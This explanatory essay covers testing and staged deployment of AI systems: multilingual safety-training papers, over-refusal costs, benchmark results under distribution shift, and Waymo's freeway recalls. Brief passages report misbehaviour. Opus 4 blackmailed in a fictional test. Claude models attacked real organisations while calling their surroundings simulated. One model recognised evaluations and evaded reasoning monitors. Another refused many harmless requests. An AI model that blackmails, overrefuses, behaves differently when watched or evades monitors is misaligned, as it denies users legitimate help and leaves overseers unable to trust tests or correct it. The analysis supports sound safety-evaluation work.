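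Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. That is strong evidence about fictional dilemmas of this kind, but much weaker evidence about other situations. Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer than Haiku 4.5, still attacked a real company in one of the 2026 security incidents. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

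### Filling the gaps in other languages

If good behaviour does not spread reliably across input regions, developers can train the model directly in the regions where it is missing. Rare languages are a natural place to start because many of them have little safety data. The main obstacle is producing that data, because well-aligned models often refuse to translate harmful requests.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gets around this by removing the harmful words before translation. A model turns a request into a template with gaps, translates the template, and fills the gaps in the new language. Filling the gaps with innocent words instead produces a matching request that the trained model should answer. The training data covers 44 languages, and the tests cover up to 60.

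The tests confirmed that a model's results in English are a poor guide to its results in translation. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers to the original English requests but gave them to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%).

Neuwinger and colleagues trained four smaller models in two steps. The first step used examples of good answers and refusals, and the second taught each model to prefer the better of its own answers. Each cell gives the result before training, after the first step and after both.

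| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3%, 3.0%, 1.4% | 10.3%, 13.4%, 6.3% | 63.3%, 50.3%, 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3%, 3.0%, 1.3% | 23.2%, 13.5%, 6.0% | 80.2%, 72.8%, 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5%, 4.3%, 2.9% | 2.7%, 28.4%, 19.8% | 83.0%, 75.6%, 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9%, 1.7%, 2.0% | 4.5%, 14.1%, 5.3% | 84.0%, 67.9%, 68.5% |

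This behaviour spread to languages outside the training data, where the models improved almost as much as in the languages in that data. But all four models got worse at mathematics, which the team attributes partly to the general instruction data it mixed in.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, avoided most of that loss by using one copy of a model to train another. The first copy, the teacher, receives a harmful request in both English and another language, such as Bengali, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The second copy, the student, receives only the Bengali request and is trained to match the teacher's word probabilities. The method needs translated requests but no example answers.

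They trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. For Llama 3 8B, the failure rate on harmful requests in Swahili, which was not used in training, fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Its scores on general tests stayed the same or rose slightly. When they instead showed the teacher ready-made refusals, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 48% to 19%.

For Qwen 3 8B in Swahili, one version of the method reduced the failure rate only from 95% to 64%. Most of the remaining failures were unusable text, and only 6.7% of responses were unsafe. Safety training could not fix the model's poor Swahili. The method also depends on safeguards that already work in English, so it may not help with culture-specific harms. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, requests about local groups or events got past models' safeguards about as often as generic requests did, but fewer than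 half of the affected behaviours were the same.

### The cost of refusing too much

The same training had different effects on the four models in the table. After both steps, Apertus 8B answered fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. Olmo became much safer, but it refused 19.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.7%.

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose Olmo receives 10,000 requests like those in the test, of which 100 are harmful. The training would prevent about 19 harmful answers and cause about 1,700 additional refusals of harmless requests, or roughly 90 for each harmful answer prevented. That might be acceptable if the harmful answers concern weapons but not if they concern insults. The real number of mistaken refusals is probably lower. People who knew the languages checked the data and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless"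 labels. When they disagreed, it was often because a softened request still seemed harmful to them. The harmless requests in the test also closely resemble harmful ones, so refusals would be rarer in everyday use.

Some models avoid harm mainly by refusing many requests. GPT-OSS-20B answered at most 0.5% of the translated harmful requests, but it also refused 32% of the harmless ones in the first test and 45% in the second. Qwen3.5-27B was equally safe in the first test and refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests, so a model can be as safe without refusing as many of them. In the second test, however, it refused 17%.

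## Testing the behaviour and revising the region in service

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from its dataset. Most of these have close neighbours in the training data, so the results show little about what happens outside the assured region. To test the fallback, developers need inputs from regions they excluded entirely from training. They also need to test the whole system, including how quickly it stops and who responds to its requests for help.

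### A test procedure

1. Hold out whole regions before training, such as every image of certain airports, every conversation in certain languages or every record from one winter. Keep them out of calibration and threshold-setting too. Then retrain with a different region held out, until each has had a turn.
2. Choose a condition that could change in service, such as the density of fog, and raise it in steps fixed in advance, from familiar inputs to inputs far beyond the training data.
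3. Test detection alone. Send the held-out inputs to the monitors and record how many trigger an alarm.
4. Test the switch alone. Trigger an alarm artificially, then measure how long the system takes to leave normal operation and whether it stays in the fallback until the condition has ended.
5. Test the fallback alone. Start the system in the fallback, under the conditions that would trigger it, and count how often it reaches a safe outcome.
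6. Test all the parts together, from the unfamiliar input to the safe outcome.
7. Repeat the combined test with many copies of the system raising alarms at once, and increase the number until the wait for help exceeds the time limit.

The separate tests show which part to repair, whereas a combined test would show only that the system had failed. A letter from NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, describes Waymo software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the car had detected a hazard, but its response was inadequate. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Those cars had detected the bus and switched to the right behaviour, but they switched back too early.

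The combined test is still necessary because the parts may do worse in the conditions that trigger them. Suppose detection works 95% of the time, the switch 98% and the fallback 97%. If these rates hold when the parts run in sequence, the system reaches a safe outcome 90% of the time. But if the developers measured the fallback in clear weather and it works only 80% of the time in fog, the system reaches a safe outcome in fog only 74% of the time. The test under heavy demand covers events like the San Francisco power cut, when hundreds of cars needed the same few operators.

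Testers should count needless abstentions as well as errors. They can let the model answer in the background when the system abstains, then check whether that answer was right. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the model was right about most of the heavy-fog images that the familiarity monitor rejected. For a system that acts, such as a car, testers can replay the situation in a simulator to see whether the normal action would have been safe.

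### Raising the shift in steps

In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues published a benchmark built on graded shift. It compares 12 methods that predict a number with a 95% range around it, using the seven engineering datasets. For most datasets, the researchers chose a variable along which engineers might extend a model's use, such as the age of concrete or the speed of a ship. They then tested at three levels:

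- **Familiar:** test records come at random from the same conditions as the training records.
- **Soft shift:** both sets cover the same range, but most test records come from one end. A record enters the training side with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.5z)), where z is how many standard deviations the variable is above its average. That is 18% for a record one standard deviation above average and 82% for a record one below.
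- **Hard shift:** in five datasets, all test records lie beyond the training range, such as concrete older than 28 days after training on younger concrete. In the other two, the situation changes in another way. Jet engines develop a fault that was absent from training, and an air-quality sensor calibrated before December stays in use over the winter.

The table shows the average coverage of six of the methods across datasets. The last column shows the average width of the range as a share of the full spread of outcomes in the dataset.

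| Method | Familiar | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal, answered points only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |

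A developer who tested only on familiar data would have little reason to prefer one conformal method over another. Their results already differ under soft shift, especially in the worst group. Under hard shift, Gaussian processes cover the most test points of the methods that always answer. They give wider ranges away from the training data, but a very wide range can be as unhelpful as a needless abstention. On one dataset of ship engines, a Gaussian process with default settings covered every test point by giving ranges twice as wide as the full spread of outcomes.

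Methods based on decision trees fail beyond the training range because a tree keeps predicting the value it learned at the edge. In a dataset on heating, models trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing had to predict the heating load at 40%. Two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value at 25% glazing, whereas the true average was 25.4. Their predicted ranges did not shift either, and covered at most 4% of the test points.

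Weighted conformal prediction is the only one of the 12 methods that can abstain. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input, and abstains when too few do. Under hard shift it abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% in the five datasets that go beyond the training range. Abstaining seems right in those five, since the other methods' prediction intervals contained the true value only 46% of the time.

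Under soft shift, many of the method's abstentions were probably needless. It abstained on 76% of points in a small yacht dataset and 54% in the heating dataset, although the training data covered both ranges. After weighting, the calibration data were worth only about 7 and 12 equally weighted examples, respectively, and a 95% range normally needs at least 19. The same model without the weights always answered, and its ranges contained the true value for 91% of points on average across six datasets. Frequent abstention also did not make the remaining answers safe. Under hard shift in the concrete dataset, the method answered only about 3% of points, and a third of those ranges missed the true value.

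The benchmark results also support holding out whole units. Calibrating on random rows, which put records from the same engine in both training and calibration, lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points, and by up to 12 in the worst group. The ranges also narrowed, so they looked more precise even though they were less reliable.

Developers cannot use familiar data to choose settings for unfamiliar conditions. Settings that did better on held-back familiar data also tended to do better on the familiar and soft-shift tests, but the correlation between held-back and hard-shift scores was 0.04, practically zero. Developers could instead choose settings using one set of held-out regions, but they would need a second set for the final test.

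The change in the air-quality sensor would be hard to detect by monitoring the inputs. For any one feature, no more than 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range. But cold weather and ageing changed the relation between the sensor's response and the true concentration of carbon monoxide. The ranges predicted by a Gaussian process had covered at least 93% of held-back readings before December, but they covered only 69% to 74% in each month from December to March. Only new measurements from a reference instrument could have revealed this drop.

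Each dataset has only one cut-off between familiar and hard-shift conditions, and only the sensor data follow a real deployment over time. The results are therefore better evidence of how methods fail than of how often they will fail.

### Removing information

Testers can also remove information from a familiar input. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) did this in January with Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1. It first received up to 18 frames of each video, and then only 6.

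| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate when answering everything | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Median confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Answer rate with a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate among those answers | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks the information to answer, because removing two-thirds of the frames barely changed its confidence. A second confidence measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to the five options, rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876.

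But confidence should track the chance of being right, which also barely changed. The model made only about ten more errors in 300 questions, probably because the frames of a short clip are often similar. The threshold also worked as intended. With fewer frames, the system abstained more often, and the error rate among its answers stayed the same.

The results by type of question are slightly more worrying. For questions about what is visible, the system answered 81 of 100 in both conditions, but its errors rose from 6 to 11. It should have abstained more often on these questions, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

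The test would be more informative if people first marked the frames that each question depends on. Testers could then remove those frames, so that abstaining is clearly the right response, and remove the same number of irrelevant frames as a comparison. A run with no frames would show how many questions the model can answer from the wording alone. Ortiz showed only the first or second half of each video, but the error rate was only about 25%, so most questions evidently did not depend on the missing half.

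Ortiz also recommends that systems in service track the number of frames and other input properties directly. An operator who watched only the abstention rate would have seen it rise by 10 percentage points, but harder questions from users could have caused the same rise.

### Why passing is limited evidence

Suppose a chatbot behaves safely in ten held-out languages, with 10,000 test conversations in each. The tests give a precise error rate for each language, but the sample size for predicting the chatbot's behaviour in an eleventh is only ten. Even if the developers had picked the ten at random from all the languages users might write in, ten successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chatbot behaves safely in at least 74% of that larger set.

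The developers can hold out only regions for which they have data, so they cannot pick test regions at random. Nobody knows how the inputs they have failed to imagine are distributed, so the tests cannot put a limit on the error rate for those inputs. A failure is much more informative than a pass, because a single failure shows that the fallback does not work everywhere outside the assured region.

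Language models pose a further problem because they may recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs than before of recognising that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

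Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, which looks like a fourfold improvement even though behaviour in real use has not changed. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for a model that recognises more tests.

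Testers can compare a model's behaviour in runs where it mentions being tested with its behaviour in the other runs. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the tests it recognises may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being less realistic. Building tests from records of real use helps with the second problem.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real organisation's systems while writing that its surroundings were simulated. Developers therefore need to test what a model does when it wrongly believes its actions have no real consequences, as well as when it mistakes a test for real use.

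The nonprofit evaluator METR weighed evidence of this kind in October 2026, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

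A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities can be sound, but it does not apply to a more capable model. The new model would need a fresh assessment even if it passed every behavioural test that the old one passed, because the old model's safety depended mainly on those limits.

### Widening a region in stages

Since tests before release leave so much open, developers can start with a small region and close supervision, and relax both as evidence accumulates. A pilot in Utah that began on 5 October 2026 follows this pattern. It allows an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision changes with the number of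 patients:

| Patients | A physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The short list limits the harm from an error because the system cannot prescribe a pill or injection, whatever it concludes. In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. In the second, the physician can only correct it, and in the third, the physician may never see it.

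If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 prescriptions, the binomial upper bound on the error rate is 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 without an error, the bound is 0.6%. Both figures hold only if the physician spots every error and later patients resemble the early ones.

They are also averages. Suppose that one patient in 200 has a condition that looks like acne but needs different treatment, and that the system always misses it. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has this condition, and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 does. With a random weekly sample of 20, the physician would see such a patient about once every ten weeks. A better sample would include more of the unusual cases, such as patients who return because the treatment has not worked.

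A patient count is therefore a weak trigger on its own. A stronger rule would require a minimum number of cases in each important group, set a limit on errors, and return the system to the previous stage if it exceeded that limit. If the company later wants to add pills, it should start again with approval of every prescription, because mistakes with pills can do more harm than the mistakes covered by the early evidence.

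### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's experience on freeways in 2026 shows how hard it is to judge when a region is ready to reopen. Waymo describes two kinds of failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. In May, cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes, because they failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

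| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed its operating procedures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes near San Francisco | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8–29 June | | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles, updates their software from 16 June and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
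| 1 October – 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter closed lanes near Burlingame | |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic | California bars Waymo from freeways from 11 November |
| By 17 November | | Waymo restricts freeway driving in its other markets |
| 19 November | | Waymo files a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

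Rivers (2026) gives the autumn dates and incident counts in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026) gives the date of the November update in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo told reporters that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company was still working on a remedy, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the only one so far was keeping the cars off freeways.

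The June update made cars better at recognising roadworks, gave roadworks more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. These changes address the known causes, but they don't show how the cars would handle a different kind of closure. The update also improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a work zone. A rolling police roadblock on an otherwise open freeway may not have met that condition.

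Freeway driving resumed nine days after the update began. The incidents listed in the second recall started on 1 October, 98 days later. If there were no incidents in between, Waymo could have concluded with 95% confidence that its cars averaged fewer than one every 33 days. There were then eight in 37 days. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, but the fleet's routes or the number of roadworks may have changed.

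Staged closures would give better evidence than days on the road without an incident. A company could set up many layouts of cones, signs, work vehicles and police cars on a closed track, and withhold some types of layout from the engineers who write the fix. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1% of such closures, it would need 299 attempts without a failure. The result would apply only to layouts like those tested, but the company would know how many closures the cars had faced. The chronology in the June report counts the closures that cars entered but not those they avoided. Eight incidents in 800 closures would be much more alarming than eight in 80,000.

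The restriction on all freeways is wider than the problem. But a rule that barred the cars only from freeways with closed lanes would not work, because the cars are bad at recognising closed lanes. The map shows which roads are freeways, so software can enforce the wider restriction reliably. Whenever developers narrow a region, the new boundary has to depend on something the system can measure, even if that excludes some safe conditions.

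Narrowing the region also has a drawback, since some passengers will travel in cars with human drivers instead. Rivers reports that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that held on freeways too, the ban could make some journeys more dangerous. But a figure for all driving doesn't show how the cars behave near people working on the road, and those workers did not choose to take part.

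California's condition for reopening freeways to Waymo is broader than the recall. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo will have to show its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. This broader condition is sensible after two rounds of fixes because it requires evidence about situations near the known failures. Meanwhile, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which resembles the first stage of the Utah pilot.

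### What should trigger a change

Operators should need less evidence to narrow a region than to widen it if the possible harm is severe and they can reverse the restriction later. These triggers follow from the cases above:

| Evidence | Change |
|---|---|
| The system leaves its region without detecting it, and someone could have been badly hurt | Narrow the region at once to a boundary that the system can measure |
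| The same kind of failure returns after a fix | Narrow the region and replace the test that approved the fix |
| Labelled samples show that correct answers have changed | Withdraw the certificate until recalibration with new labels |
| The developers install a new model or new sensors | Repeat the tests before relying on earlier evidence |
| Supervised use and held-out tests meet error limits set in advance, including in rare groups | Widen by one step, with a rule for going back |

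The first trigger does not require a statistically significant rise, because a monitor that labels a small share of traffic can take thousands of inputs to detect a change. An incident report can justify narrowing a region, but because people notice some failures more than others, a lack of reports does not justify widening one.

A failure that returns after a fix is more serious than the first one because it also casts doubt on the test that approved the fix. Waymo's school-bus recall followed the same pattern as the freeway case. NHTSA is investigating whether a software update failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing lights, and most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal. Testing the next fix only on the situations in which the last one failed would repeat the mistake.

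Operators should write these triggers down before the system enters service, when they have less reason to explain an incident away. In April, Waymo restricted freeway driving after six incidents, but in November its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes after eight incidents. There may have been a good reason for the difference, such as many more closures passed safely, but a written limit would have required the company to give that reason or stop.
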